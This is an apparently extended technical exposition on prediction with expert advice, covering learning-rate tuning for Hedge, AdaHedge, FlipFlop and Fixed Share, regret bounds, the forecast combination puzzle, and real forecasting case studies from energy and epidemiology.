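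- **The rival has been lucky.** On average it trails by at least Δt. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it trails by less than half of that is at most e^(−tΔ²/8).
- **The learning rate is too low.** If the rival trails by Δt/2 or more, its weight is at most about e^(−Δ√(t ln N/2)) times the best expert's.

Both terms must be multiplied by N to cover all the rivals. By round t₀, they are small enough to offset this factor. Over all later rounds, the luck term then adds up to at most 8/Δ + Δ, and the learning-rate term to at most 16/Δ. Since Δ is at most 1/Δ, the total for the second phase is at most 25/Δ.

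The argument works for every Δ because η falls in proportion to 1/√t. Multiplying a lead of Δt/2 by η = 2√(ln N/t) gives Δ√(t ln N), which exceeds ln N once t is above ln N/Δ². The combined weight of the rivals then starts to vanish. The best expert's lead becomes reliable at the same point, up to a constant factor.

No rule that follows or mixes the experts can guarantee expected regret of a lower order than ln N/Δ. Mourtada and Gaïffas consider a pool in which one expert has an error rate of ½ − Δ and all the others are wrong half the time. Identifying the better expert takes on the order of ln N/Δ² rounds. For any learner, the expected regret is at least ln N/(256Δ) for at least one choice of the good expert, if N is at least 4, Δ is below ¼ and the game isn't extremely short.

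### How useful the bound is

The constants in these results are far apart. For four experts and a gap of 0.2, the upper bound is 153 and the lower bound is 0.03. A bound of 153 is useless in a game of 100 rounds, since no learner can make more than 100 mistakes. The worst-case bound of √(T ln N) = 11.8 is useful here, and it stays smaller than the other upper bound until about round 16,800.

The theorem therefore shows that the regret levels off, but gives little idea of the level. The concentration bound for FTL is also loose. It gives 24 in this case, but if the four experts err independently at rates of 30%, 50%, 50% and 50%, summing the bounds for the three rivals gives only 3.75.

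In simulations with the pool of ten, averaged over 50 runs, Mourtada and Gaïffas found that the regret of decreasing Hedge levelled off close to that of FTL and AdaHedge. Constant η and the doubling trick gave much higher regret.

Decreasing Hedge also works after a difficult start. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove a similar bound for any sequence of losses in which, from some round τ on, the best expert leads every other expert by at least Δt after t rounds. The early rounds add a term of order √(τ ln N), even if an opponent chose them. In their simulation of such a sequence, two experts alternate as in FTL's worst case until round 79, after which one of them is always right. A third expert loses ¾ every round. FTL loses almost all of the first 80 rounds and ends with a regret of about 40. Constant η and the doubling trick incur most of their regret later, when they are slow to move their weight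 to the good expert.

One weakness of decreasing Hedge is that its learning rate falls even when the losses have no noise. Suppose one of two experts loses 0 every round and the other loses 0.01. After 10,000 rounds, FTL's regret is 0.005, while decreasing Hedge's is about 25. *Relaxing the I.I.D. Assumption* (Bilodeau, Negrea and Roy, 2020) identifies another weakness, in a setting where the distribution of the data can change from round to round within a fixed set of distributions. Decreasing Hedge has the best possible order of regret when the set contains a single distribution and when it contains all of them. For sets in between, it needs a learning rate tuned to the set to achieve this, and the learner doesn't know the set.

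### When the best expert rarely errs

Another kind of bound depends on L* instead of Δ. It holds no matter how the losses are generated, and it is low whenever some expert has a low total loss.

The earlier bound on Hedge's expected mistakes, (ηL* + ln N)/(1 − e^(−η)), is of this kind, and it favours a high η when L* is small. With η tuned to L*, Freund and Schapire's bound is

regret ≤ √(2L* ln N) + ln N.

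For four experts and 10,000 rounds, where the worst-case bound is 83, this gives:

| L* | Small-loss bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 13.2 |
| 500 | 38.6 |
| 5,000 | 119.1 |

The small-loss bound is better if the best expert is wrong in less than about 24% of rounds. However, if that expert has a constant error rate above zero, L* grows in proportion to T, so the bound still grows like √T, while a bound based on the gap does not.

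In *Improved second-order bounds for prediction with expert advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2007) call bounds that depend on T "zero-order" and those that depend on L* "first-order". Their "second-order" bounds depend on sums of squared losses or on the variance of the losses. These bounds imply regret of order √(L*(T − L*)/T × ln N), plus smaller terms, for a learner who knows neither T nor L* in advance. This is small when L* is close to T, as well as when L* is close to 0, which matters if the losses represent missed gains and even the best expert gains little.

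### An almost perfect expert

When one expert is perfect, the halving algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes. Brânzei and Peres (2018), in *Online Learning with an Almost Perfect Expert*, describe a rule that makes at most half that number on average. It considers only the experts who have not yet made a mistake. If a share x of them forms the majority, the rule chooses the majority's prediction with probability 1 + log₄ x. This probability is 50% when they are evenly split, 79% when three quarters agree and 100% when all of them do.

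To see why it works, let k be the number of experts still without a mistake and follow log₄ k:

- If the majority is right, k shrinks to xk and log₄ k falls by −log₄ x. This is exactly the probability that the learner was wrong.
- If the minority is right, log₄ k falls by −log₄(1 − x). The learner was wrong with probability 1 + log₄ x, which is no more than this fall because x(1 − x) is at most ¼.

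The expected number of mistakes in each round is therefore at most the fall in log₄ k. Log₄ k starts at log₄ N and can't go below zero, because the perfect expert always remains. With 1,000 experts, the rule makes at most 5.0 mistakes on average. Following a random expert among those without a mistake can lead to 6.5 on average, and halving can make 9.

If the best expert may make up to b mistakes, where b is at least 1 and below ½ ln N, Brânzei and Peres prove that the optimal learner's expected number of mistakes is at most

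(1 + 2b/ln N) × (log₄ N + b log₄(log₂ N / b)).

For 1,000 experts and b = 1, this is 8.6. Their lower bound is 5.5, and the best bound for Hedge is 10.2. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) extends small-loss bounds to possibly infinite classes of predictors. The optimal regret is of order √(bd) + d, where the Littlestone dimension d measures how complex the class is and replaces ln N.

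### AdaHedge: tuning by the losses seen so far

AdaHedge, developed by de Rooij and colleagues, lowers its learning rate only when the data require it. Its tuning comes from the proof of Hedge's regret bound. In each round, the total weight shrinks by some factor, which we can write as e^(−ηm). Hedge's loss h is at least m, and Hoeffding's inequality shows that the difference h − m, called the mixability gap, is at most η/8. The usual tuning assumes the worst case of η/8 in every round. AdaHedge instead adds up the actual differences. If their sum so far is G, the next learning rate is

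η = ln N / G.

At the start G is zero and η is infinite, so AdaHedge begins as FTL. G hardly grows when one expert has nearly all the weight or when all the experts have similar losses. In a stochastic setting with a gap, G therefore stops growing and AdaHedge's regret stays bounded.

De Rooij and colleagues prove that the regret is at most 2G, and that for any sequence it is at most

2√(L*(T − L*)/T × ln N) + (16/3) ln N + 2.

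For four experts, 10,000 rounds and L* = 50, this is 26, about twice the bound for a learner who knew L* in advance. Multiplying every loss by the same constant leaves AdaHedge's weights unchanged, so it learns as quickly from losses of 0 and 0.01 as from losses of 0 and 1.

AdaHedge can enter what de Rooij and colleagues call a "nasty feedback loop". A few difficult early rounds increase G and so lower η. The weights then become more even, which makes later mixability gaps larger and lowers η further. As a result, AdaHedge can have high regret on data where FTL would have low regret.

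### Combining Follow-the-Leader with a worst-case guarantee

Running Hedge with FTL and AdaHedge as its two experts is an imperfect remedy because it adds its own regret, which can be of order √T even if FTL's regret is close to zero.

FlipFlop, also by de Rooij and colleagues, alternates between FTL and AdaHedge and keeps a separate sum of mixability gaps for each. It starts with FTL and switches to AdaHedge when FTL's sum exceeds about 1.9 times AdaHedge's. It switches back when AdaHedge's sum exceeds about 1.24 times FTL's. Its regret is at most 5.64 times FTL's regret plus 4.64, and also at most 5.64√(L*(T − L*)/T × ln N) plus terms that don't grow with T. For four experts these terms add up to 66, so the second guarantee is of little use in short games.

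*The SMART Approach to Instance-Optimal Online Learning* (Banerjee, Bhatt and Yu, 2024) gets a smaller factor with a simpler rule that switches at most once. FTL's regret so far never decreases, and the learner can calculate it from past losses. SMART follows the leader until this regret exceeds the worst-case bound of another rule, such as Hedge. It then uses that rule for the rest of the game, ignoring all earlier losses.

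If FTL's regret stays below the threshold, SMART is identical to FTL. Otherwise, its regret is at most the threshold plus 1 before the switch, and at most the other rule's worst-case bound after it. Its total regret is therefore at most 1 plus twice the lower of FTL's regret and that bound. For four experts and 100 rounds, with Hedge as the other rule, the total is at most 17.7.

The problem resembles deciding when to stop renting skis and buy a pair, without knowing how long the season will last. As in that problem, randomising the time of the switch reduces the factor, here from 2 to 1.58. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that no rule can achieve a factor below 1.43 in general. SMART needs T to set its threshold, whereas FlipFlop works without it. FlipFlop's guarantee also improves when L* is small. The version of SMART that adapts to an unknown L* has a weaker guarantee of this kind.

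### Four experiments with two experts

De Rooij and colleagues tested these rules on four artificial sequences of 1,000 rounds with two experts, A and B. After a hand-picked first round, exactly one expert loses 1 in each round, and that expert is chosen to keep B's lead close to a target that depends on the round number t. The sequences contain no random noise. The table's figures for FTL and for Hedge with η = 1 follow directly from the sequences.

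| Target for B's lead | Final losses (A, B) | FTL's regret | Hedge with η = 1 | AdaHedge | FlipFlop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 499.5, 500 | 499.75 | 123 | Grows slowly | Alternates between fast and slow growth |
| 1.5 | 501, 499 | 0.5 | 75 | Grows slowly | Levels off |
| t^0.4 | 508, 492 | 0.5 | Low | Keeps growing | Levels off |
| t^0.6 | 532, 468 | 0.5 | Low | Levels off | Levels off |

The first two sequences, from the section on FTL, look almost the same but need opposite learning rates. In the first, the regret becomes negligible when η is below about 0.01. In the second, an infinite η is best, and the constant η tuned for 1,000 rounds has a regret of about 10, compared with FTL's 0.5.

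FlipFlop does reasonably well on all four sequences. On the first, it does badly while following the leader, but those periods are short. On the second, it returns to FTL and stays with it permanently.

AdaHedge enters the feedback loop on the third sequence but not on the fourth, where B's lead grows faster. De Rooij and colleagues report that, for independent losses, AdaHedge's regret stays bounded if the best expert's expected lead grows at least as fast as t raised to some power greater than ½. With a fixed gap Δ, the expected lead grows in proportion to t, so the condition holds.

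## When differences between experts are small

When one expert is clearly better than the rest, FTL and well-tuned MW soon find it. But the experts may barely differ from one another, like four forecasters who are wrong in 30%, 31%, 31% and 32% of rounds, and then it matters little which one the learner copies. The experts may also barely beat chance, like a panel whose members are each right 51% of the time. Copying any one of them is then almost useless, so the learner has to combine many.

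### How long a record has to be

With a gap of Δ between the best expert and the rest, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that any of the N − 1 rivals has caught up after t rounds to (N − 1)e^(−tΔ²/2), as in the last section. This falls to 5% at

t = 2 ln(20(N − 1)) / Δ².

| Gap Δ | 2 experts | 4 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 150 rounds | 205 | 496 |
| 0.1 | 600 | 819 | 1,981 |
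| 0.05 | 2,397 | 3,276 | 7,922 |
| 0.01 | 59,915 | 81,887 | 198,050 |

Halving the gap makes the required record four times as long. The number of experts matters much less, since going from four to 1,000 makes the record only 2.4 times as long.

These figures are upper limits, because the inequality allows for the noisiest possible losses. If one of four experts is wrong 30% of the time, the others are wrong 35% of the time, and their errors are all independent, a normal approximation gives about 800 rounds instead of 3,276. At one round a week, 800 rounds would still take about 15 years.

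Correlated errors make a vote less reliable but the best expert easier to identify. When two experts are both right or both wrong in a round, the difference between their totals doesn't change, so the round adds no noise to the comparison. If each of the 35% experts disagrees with the best one in only 10% of rounds, about 200 rounds are enough to identify the best.

### The hardest gap

A learner that can't identify the best expert may still have low regret. Following a rival that is worse by Δ costs Δ per round on average, or ΔT over the whole game, which is little if Δ is tiny. If Δ is large, the learner finds the best expert early, and its regret is of order ln N/Δ. The two amounts are equal at

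Δ = √(ln N / T),

where both are √(T ln N), the same order as the worst-case regret. Mourtada and Gaïffas point out that their lower bound for a known gap gives the familiar worst-case lower bound when Δ has this size. For four experts, the hardest gap is about 0.12 over 100 rounds and 0.012 over 10,000.

The table below gives estimates for FTL with two independent experts over 1,000 rounds. The better expert is wrong 30% of the time, and the last two columns show expected mistakes beyond that expert's total.

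| Gap Δ | Chance that the worse expert leads after 1,000 rounds | Extra mistakes by FTL | Extra mistakes from always following the worse expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 31% | 3.7 | 10 |
| 0.025 | 11% | 5.5 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 0.8% | 4.3 | 50 |
| 0.1 | below 0.01% | 2.3 | 100 |
| 0.2 | below 0.01% | 1.3 | 200 |

Over 1,000 rounds, FTL makes the most extra mistakes when the gap between the two experts' error rates is close to √(ln 2/1,000) ≈ 0.026, and even then it makes only about one extra mistake in every 180 rounds. At a gap of 0.01, FTL is often still following the worse expert after 1,000 rounds, but that expert makes only one more mistake per 100 rounds than the other.

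When experts are about equally accurate, learning which one is best can't gain much, but a majority vote sometimes can. Suppose three independent experts are right 70%, 69% and 68% of the time. A learner that picks one at random is right 69% of the time, and one that knows who is best is right 70% of the time. A majority vote is right 77% of the time from the first round. The more the experts' errors overlap, the smaller this advantage usually is.

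### Experts who barely beat chance

If N independent experts are each right with probability ½ + ε, the fraction of correct votes averages ½ + ε and has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√N). The majority vote is reliable only when this standard deviation is well below ε, so the number of experts required grows like 1/ε².

| Number of experts, each right 51% of the time | Majority vote is right |
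|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% |
| 11 | 52.7% |
| 101 | 58.0% |
| 1,001 | 73.7% |
| 10,001 | 97.7% |

A majority vote is right 95% of the time with about 65 experts who are each right 60% of the time, about 270 at 55%, or about 6,800 at 51%.

Panels of thousands are also very sensitive to correlation. An average correlation of just 0.01 between the experts' errors limits a panel of any size to 100 effective votes, by the formula in the section on majority vote. If each expert is right 51% of the time, this limits the majority's accuracy to about 58%.

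FTL and Hedge can't help when the differences between experts are small, because they follow one expert at a time and even the best expert may be right only 53% of the time.

A learner could in principle find better weights than equal ones. The ideal log-odds weights are 0.04 for a 51% expert and 0.12 for a 53% expert, so the better expert should count three times as much. But after 100 rounds, an expert's observed accuracy has a standard error of five percentage points, which is larger than either expert's advantage over chance. About 38% of experts with 51% accuracy will have been wrong more often than right. A learner that computed log-odds weights from these records would count their votes for the other side, a mistake that equal votes avoid. By Hoeffding's inequality, it takes up to 15,000 rounds to reduce the chance of this mistake to 5% for a single expert.

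### Averaging numbers

Most published comparisons of real forecasters involve numbers, such as next year's growth rate, rather than yes/no questions. The usual way to combine them is to take the average and measure its squared error. This works differently from voting, because forecasts that are too high and too low partly cancel out. In any single round,

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error of the forecasters − average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean.

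Suppose two economists forecast growth of 2% and 4%, and the outcome is 3.5%. Their squared errors are 2.25 and 0.25, which average 1.25. Each forecast is 1 percentage point from their mean of 3%, so the squared error of the mean forecast is 1.25 − 1² = 0.25.

The average forecast can therefore never do worse in any round than the forecasters do on average, whereas a majority vote can lose up to twice as much as the average expert. Averaging gains nothing if everyone makes the same forecast.

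Equal weights also leave little room for improvement when the forecasters are about equally good. Suppose two forecasters have independent errors that average zero, with mean squared errors of 1 and 1.2. Their simple average has a mean squared error of 0.55, far below the better forecaster's. The best possible weights, 54.5% and 45.5%, reduce it only to 0.545. Under these assumptions, the simple average beats the better of two forecasters as long as the other's mean squared error is less than three times as high.

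### The forecast combination puzzle

In 1969 the economists John Bates and Clive Granger showed how to calculate the weights that minimise the mean squared error of a combined forecast. Forecasters can estimate these weights from past data by ordinary regression. In practice, equal weights often do as well or better, a finding that Stock and Watson named the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), they found that combinations could do well compared with single models, but that the best weights often responded little or not at all to past data. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) continues research on the puzzle.

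The main explanation is that the learner has to estimate the weights, and the errors in its estimates cost more than better weights would gain. The example with two forecasters shows how this works. If w is the weight on the better forecaster, the mean squared error of the combination is

0.545 + 2.2 × (w − 0.545)².

The best weight here is 0.545, and the lowest mean squared error happens to be almost equal to it. Equal weights miss the best weight by 0.045, so to do better, a learner has to estimate the weight with a typical error below that. With normally distributed errors and ordinary regression, this takes about 120 rounds, or 30 years of quarterly forecasts. If the experts' mean squared errors are 1 and 2 instead, equal weights are much further from the best ones, and the learner needs only about 10 rounds.

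Weighting a real pool of forecasters is usually harder than this, because there are more weights to estimate and the forecasters' errors are correlated. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes earlier work in which the estimated weights were often further from the true optimum than equal weights were.

This explanation works only if the possible gain is small, as *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, points out. The review cites work by Graham Elliott that put limits on the gain and found that it was often too small to make up for estimation error. Ballarin and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Elliott and Liao with a similar conclusion. When forecast errors meet restrictions based on real data, the best weights may gain little over equal ones even if the learner knows them exactly.

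*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) gives a different reason, based on the statistical tests that researchers use to compare combinations. When two combinations use the same models, noise in the models' forecasts can outweigh the effect of even large differences in weights, so the combinations may not differ meaningfully. This helps explain why so many comparisons end in a tie, but not why equal weights would win.

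In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tested whether other ways of combining professional forecasts could beat a simple average. They used the European Central Bank's survey, which regularly asks economists to predict growth, unemployment and inflation in the euro area. The methods they tried included weights based on past performance, regression estimates of the best weights, and averages that leave out extreme forecasts. Only a few methods beat the simple average for growth and unemployment, but the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation. However, anyone who tries many methods on one short record should expect a few to beat the average by luck.

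In other studies of real forecasts, the outcome seems to depend mainly on how similar the experts are, how stable their ranking is and how long a record the learner has. These studies also differ in other ways, so they can't show how much each factor matters.

### Forecasters who resemble each other

In *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*, De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026) predicted French electricity consumption a day ahead. They ran the same model with weather forecasts from three sources, which gave them three closely related experts. They compared equal weights with several kinds of learned weights, including those from a method in the same family as MW that updates the weights after every outcome. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in megawatts.

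| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single weather source | 1,112 | 1,000 |
| Worst single weather source | 1,251 | 1,072 |
| Equal weights | 1,097 | 957 |
| Fixed weights estimated from 2021–2022 | 1,085 | 961 |
| Online weights | 1,090 | 958 |
| Weights that depend on the temperature | 1,082 | 960 |

All four combinations beat the best single source in both years, and equal weights achieved most of the improvement. The learned weights were up to 1.4% better than equal weights in 2023 and slightly worse in 2024. Learning the weights could add little because the three experts were similar. A lack of data is probably not the main reason, since the record was long.

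### When the ranking keeps changing

An expert's past record is less useful if the best expert changes. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, by Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), describes how this affected the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined weekly forecasts from many research teams. Each team predicted a range of possible outcomes for every state, and the score penalised both wide ranges and ranges that missed the actual outcome.

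The trained combination took the ten teams with the best recent scores and gave each a weight proportional to e^(−θ × score). This is the MW formula, except that the score covers only the previous 12 weeks and the Hub chose a new θ every week to fit that period. The untrained combination was the equally weighted median of all the teams' forecasts. An equally weighted mean was usually worse, because a single absurd forecast could ruin it.

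The trained combination did better than the untrained one for both cases and deaths up to April 2021, while the researchers were still developing their methods. They then stopped changing the methods and tested them on new forecasts until March 2022. For deaths, the trained combination did better in nearly every week, and the Hub adopted it in November 2021. For cases, it did much worse than the untrained one, with an average score about 2,400 weekly cases higher (higher is worse).

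Ray and colleagues attribute the difference to how consistently the teams performed. A few teams were consistently good at predicting deaths, partly because a rise in cases gives advance warning of a rise in deaths. Cases have no early signal that is nearly as useful. In July 2021 only one team predicted the rapid growth of the Delta wave, and for a time it had by far the best score. It kept predicting growth as the wave subsided, and within weeks it had the worst score. The trained combination was increasing this team's weight just as its forecasts were going wrong. The same happened with another team in the Omicron wave. This is similar to FTL's worst case, in which the learner always follows an expert one round too late, although here no adversary was choosing the data.

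Influenza forecasts also gave mixed results. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, by Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), covers three seasons of US hospital admissions, with 14 to 23 weeks of combined forecasts in each. They tested six trained versions, which combined forecasts by mean or median and set weights using scores from the previous two, four or six weeks. No team could have more than 30% of the weight. The table shows some of their national results, with each trained version's score divided by that of the equally weighted median. A ratio below 1 means that the trained version was better.

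| Trained version | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |

In every season, at least one trained version beat the equal-weight median nationally, and at least one did so for the states. Trained versions won 23 of the 36 comparisons across all versions, seasons and levels. But someone has to choose the version before the season starts, and none of the six won every time. The version with the best national result in 2024–25 had done more than twice as badly as equal weights two years earlier. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the equally weighted median may be preferable until one trained version is more consistent.

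The teams' models also changed from year to year, so the weights had to start from scratch every season. Frutos and colleagues suggest testing methods that begin with equal weights and adjust gradually as evidence accumulates, as MW with a low learning rate does.

### Where learned weights win

Electricity companies have long records and models that work in different ways. In *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues (2012) combined 24 models of French consumption, from three families, over 320 days. They forecast consumption for each half-hour, which gave 15,360 rounds. Some of the models made no forecast at certain times.

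| Method | Typical error (gigawatts) |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.782 |
| Equal weights | 0.724 |
| MW, using each model's own error | 0.724 |
| Best fixed weights in hindsight | 0.683 |
| MW, using each model's effect on the combination | 0.640 |
| The same, allowing for changes in the best weights | 0.623 |

The figure for the best single model covers only the half-hours it forecast. The online methods set their own learning rates as they ran.

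Ordinary MW did no better than equal weights, even with a record this long. It weights each model by its own accuracy, so a high learning rate moves the weight towards the best single model, which here was worse than the equal-weight average. When Devaine and colleagues set the learning rate high, the error rose to about 0.78.

The more successful version changes what counts as a loss. If the combined forecast was too high, models with lower forecasts gain weight, and vice versa. A mediocre model can therefore get a large weight if it tends to correct the others' mistakes. The benchmark is the best fixed weighted average instead of the best single expert. This version's error was 12% below that of equal weights, and it also beat them by about 9% on a Slovakian dataset with 35 models and 1,095 days.

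The learning rate that gives the best theoretical guarantee did poorly on both datasets. It is set for the largest possible squared errors, which are much larger than the actual differences between the models. On the French data, it was so low that the weights hardly moved and the result was the same as with equal weights. To be a strong baseline, MW therefore needs a learning rate that suits the size of the differences between the experts, as well as a low regret bound.

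Learning from each model's effect on the combination also worked when conditions changed suddenly. In *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, Wang, Goude and Yao (2026) trained seven models on French electricity consumption from 2012 to 2018 and tested them on the next 746 days, which included the first COVID-19 lockdown. The online combination had a typical error of 1,004 megawatts, compared with 1,298 for the best of the seven models.

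Even so, its error during the lockdown was 2,453 megawatts, more than three times as high as before. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and the highest forecast, so it can't correct an error all the models share. Wang and colleagues therefore added 16 experts that recombine the original forecasts and correct their recent errors, each with a different memory length. The error during the lockdown fell to 1,086 megawatts, and the overall error to 656. On two other datasets, where the original models' errors were much more correlated, the same method improved the forecasts by less than 0.5%.

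Online weights have also improved weather forecasts. In *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part I*, Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues (2025) combined several weather models using MW and related methods. The combined forecasts beat those of the individual models and the National Blend of Models, an established combination method.

Ballarin and colleagues' success in forecasting growth is more surprising, because their record was only 48 quarters long. They combined 1,000 neural networks whose internal connections were random and stayed fixed during training. By the formula at the start of this section, 48 rounds are enough to be 95% sure of finding the best of 1,000 experts only if the gap is at least 0.64. The table shows results for the paper's best network design, with errors relative to always predicting the average growth rate from the training period.

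| Method | Networks differ only in their random connections | Networks also differ in two settings |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.730 | 0.832 |
| Hedge with a constant η | 0.688 | 0.630 |
| AdaHedge | 0.590 | 0.484 |
| FTL | 0.587 | 0.465 |

Varying the settings made the simple average worse and the learning rules better. About a fifth of the networks in the more varied pool had a setting that pushed their forecasts close to zero. The simple average gave these networks about a fifth of the weight, while a learner could drop them quickly without having to find the best network. Ballarin and colleagues note that their result is consistent with another finding by Elliott and Liao, that the gains from better weights come mainly from discarding some forecasts and averaging the rest.

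FTL's success is harder to explain, since it usually copies a single network. When the networks differed only in their random connections, FTL's error was close to that of the very best networks or lower. Luck may have contributed because there were so few quarters, but the result held up fairly well when Ballarin and colleagues limited the influence of extreme errors. FTL beat the simple average in 14 of the paper's 16 pools of networks, and AdaHedge did so in all 16.

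## When an expert is adversarial

Hedge's regret bound holds for every sequence of losses, so it covers experts who are malicious or working together. But it limits only the learner's total loss over the whole game, relative to the best expert in the pool. The learner may still make a long run of mistakes at a bad moment, or ignore useful information that a bad expert reveals. The examples below assume that the learner learns the true outcome every round.

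### An expert who is nearly always wrong

Suppose four experts make independent errors and are right 5%, 65%, 50% and 50% of the time. At least three of them are right in 18.3% of rounds, and exactly two in 40.9%. If a coin toss breaks ties, majority vote is right 18.3% + ½ × 40.9% = 38.75% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Without the 5% expert, a majority vote of the other three would be right 57.5% of the time.

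The bad expert soon has little influence on FTL and MW, because it makes an average of 0.6 more mistakes per round than the 65% expert. After 20 rounds at η = 0.33, its weight in MW is about 2% of the 65% expert's. FTL's expected regret never exceeds 3.9, by the same calculation as in the section on clearly better experts, so over 1,000 rounds it makes at most about 354 mistakes on average, compared with about 612 for majority vote.

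The 5% expert is the most informative of the four, because doing the opposite of what it advises would be right 95% of the time. But neither FTL nor MW does better than the 65% expert in the long run. They can reduce an expert's influence to zero but, unlike the log-odds weights, they can't make it negative.

The standard remedy is to add every expert's opposite to the pool. This doubles N from 4 to 8 and raises Hedge's regret bound over 100 rounds from 8.3 to 10.2. The best expert now makes about 5 mistakes instead of 35, so the bound on Hedge's expected mistakes falls from about 43 to about 15. FTL's expected regret is still at most 3.9.

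An expert with L mistakes in t rounds has weight e^(−ηL), and its opposite has weight e^(−η(t − L)). The two always vote on different sides, so only the difference between their weights affects a weighted vote. The opposite has the larger weight once the expert has been wrong more than half the time. FTL copies or reverses the expert whose error rate is furthest from 50%. Majority vote gains nothing from adding the opposites, because each expert and its opposite cancel out and every round ends in a tie.

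### When reversing an expert is unsafe

Reversing an expert works only as long as the expert keeps being wrong. Suppose the 5% expert is a computer model whose yes and no labels someone accidentally swapped. After 100 rounds, its opposite has made about 5 mistakes and the 65% expert about 35. Then someone fixes the labels. The opposite is now wrong 95% of the time, but FTL keeps following it for about 50 rounds, until its lead of 30 mistakes is gone. FTL makes about 48 mistakes in those rounds, compared with about 18 for the 65% expert. A malicious source could do this on purpose, by giving bad advice until the learner reverses it and then giving good advice.

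MohammadpourAzari, Zarei and Fazli (2026), in *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions*, studied a similar problem in stock markets. Using 24 stocks, they developed a strategy that did the reverse of what a set of predictions recommended. They fixed this choice before testing it on 82 other stocks. There, neither reversing the predictions nor following them beat a portfolio that held all the stocks in equal amounts.

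This result is a good reason not to assume that a source worth reversing in one setting will be worth reversing in another. It doesn't show that the predictions changed direction, because trading costs could make even uninformative predictions fail whether they were followed or reversed.

MohammadpourAzari and colleagues propose a learner that chooses among following the predictions, reversing them and holding a safe portfolio that ignores them. When the evidence for either direction is weak, the learner moves weight to the safe portfolio. They also limit how much money the learner can risk. In a test they designed after seeing the first results, the protected account stayed within 0.16% of the safe portfolio throughout. This shows that the limits on losses worked, but not that the predictions were useful.

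### Earning trust and then betraying it

An expert can also give good advice for a long time and then start to mislead. Suppose it has made k fewer mistakes than its only rival, and from then on it is always wrong while the rival is always right. FTL follows it for k more rounds, making a mistake in each, until the two are tied. FTL then makes another half a mistake, on average, in the tied round.

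Hedge does no better. The traitor starts the betrayal with e^(ηk) times the rival's weight, and each mistake multiplies this ratio by e^(−η), so the weights are equal after k rounds. Over the first 2k + 1 rounds of the betrayal, the traitor's lead goes from k to −k. Hedge's probabilities of following the traitor when it leads by j and when it trails by j add up to 1, so Hedge makes exactly k + ½ mistakes on average in these rounds. A higher η concentrates more of these mistakes in the first k rounds.

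The same argument applies to any rule that treats the two experts alike and depends only on the difference between their records. Calder and Drenska's optimal learner for randomly stopped games is one such rule. If the rival is right only 65% of the time, the lead shrinks more slowly and lasts about k/0.65 rounds.

In an example with 1,000 rounds, Expert A is always right in the first 500 and always wrong in the last 500. Expert B is wrong in every fifth round of the first 500 and right in all other rounds. The last row of the table is for Fixed Share, a version of MW explained below.

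| | Mistakes in the first half | Mistakes in the second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Expert B | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Majority vote (coin toss for ties) | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| FTL | 0.5 | 100.5 | 101 |
| Hedge (η = 0.074) | 9.6 | 100.5 | 110 |
| Fixed Share | 4 | 18 | 22 |

FTL is wrong 100 rounds in a row, but its regret is only 1, because B also makes 100 mistakes. The regret bound holds easily here, but that doesn't help someone who needed good advice in round 501. Regret counts all rounds equally, and the learner gained as much from trusting A early as it lost later. If some rounds matter more, the learner can give them larger losses, but A can still be right in low-stakes rounds and wrong in high-stakes ones.

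### Fixed Share

Fixed Share, which Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, introduced, limits how much trust an expert can accumulate. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, describe a version with two steps after every round:

1. The learner updates each expert's share of the weight as in Hedge.
2. It takes a small fraction α of every share and divides the total equally among the experts.

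An expert whose share is v after the first step therefore has (1 − α)v + α/N after the second. The table uses α = 0.001 and η = 0.27. With two experts, neither expert's share can then fall below 0.05%, so B needs at most about 28 rounds of being right while A is wrong to match A's share, even if A has been reliable for a million rounds. In the example, B took about 17.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues compare the learner with a sequence of experts that changes at most m times. For every such sequence, the learner's expected loss exceeds the sequence's loss by at most

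[(m + 1) ln N + m ln(1/α) + (T − 1 − m) ln(1/(1 − α))]/η + ηT/8,

as long as α is no more than about m/T. With m = 1 and the best α and η, this is 68 in the example. The best sequence follows A for 500 rounds and then B, and makes no mistakes, so the actual difference was 22.

The bound grows with the number of changes because the learner has to find out when each change happened and which expert is now best. For squared error and similar losses, Herbster and Warmuth's bound is of order m ln N + m ln(T/m), without the usual √T. The learner needs only one weight per expert, although there are N^T possible sequences of experts. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) explains that Fixed Share makes the same predictions as MW would if MW treated every sequence as an expert and gave more starting weight to sequences with fewer changes.

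Another bound from Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues applies more directly to betrayal. In any stretch of 100 rounds with four experts, and with η and α tuned for stretches of this length, the learner's expected loss is at most 18.7 more than that of the best expert in that stretch. This holds however long the game is and whatever happened before the stretch.

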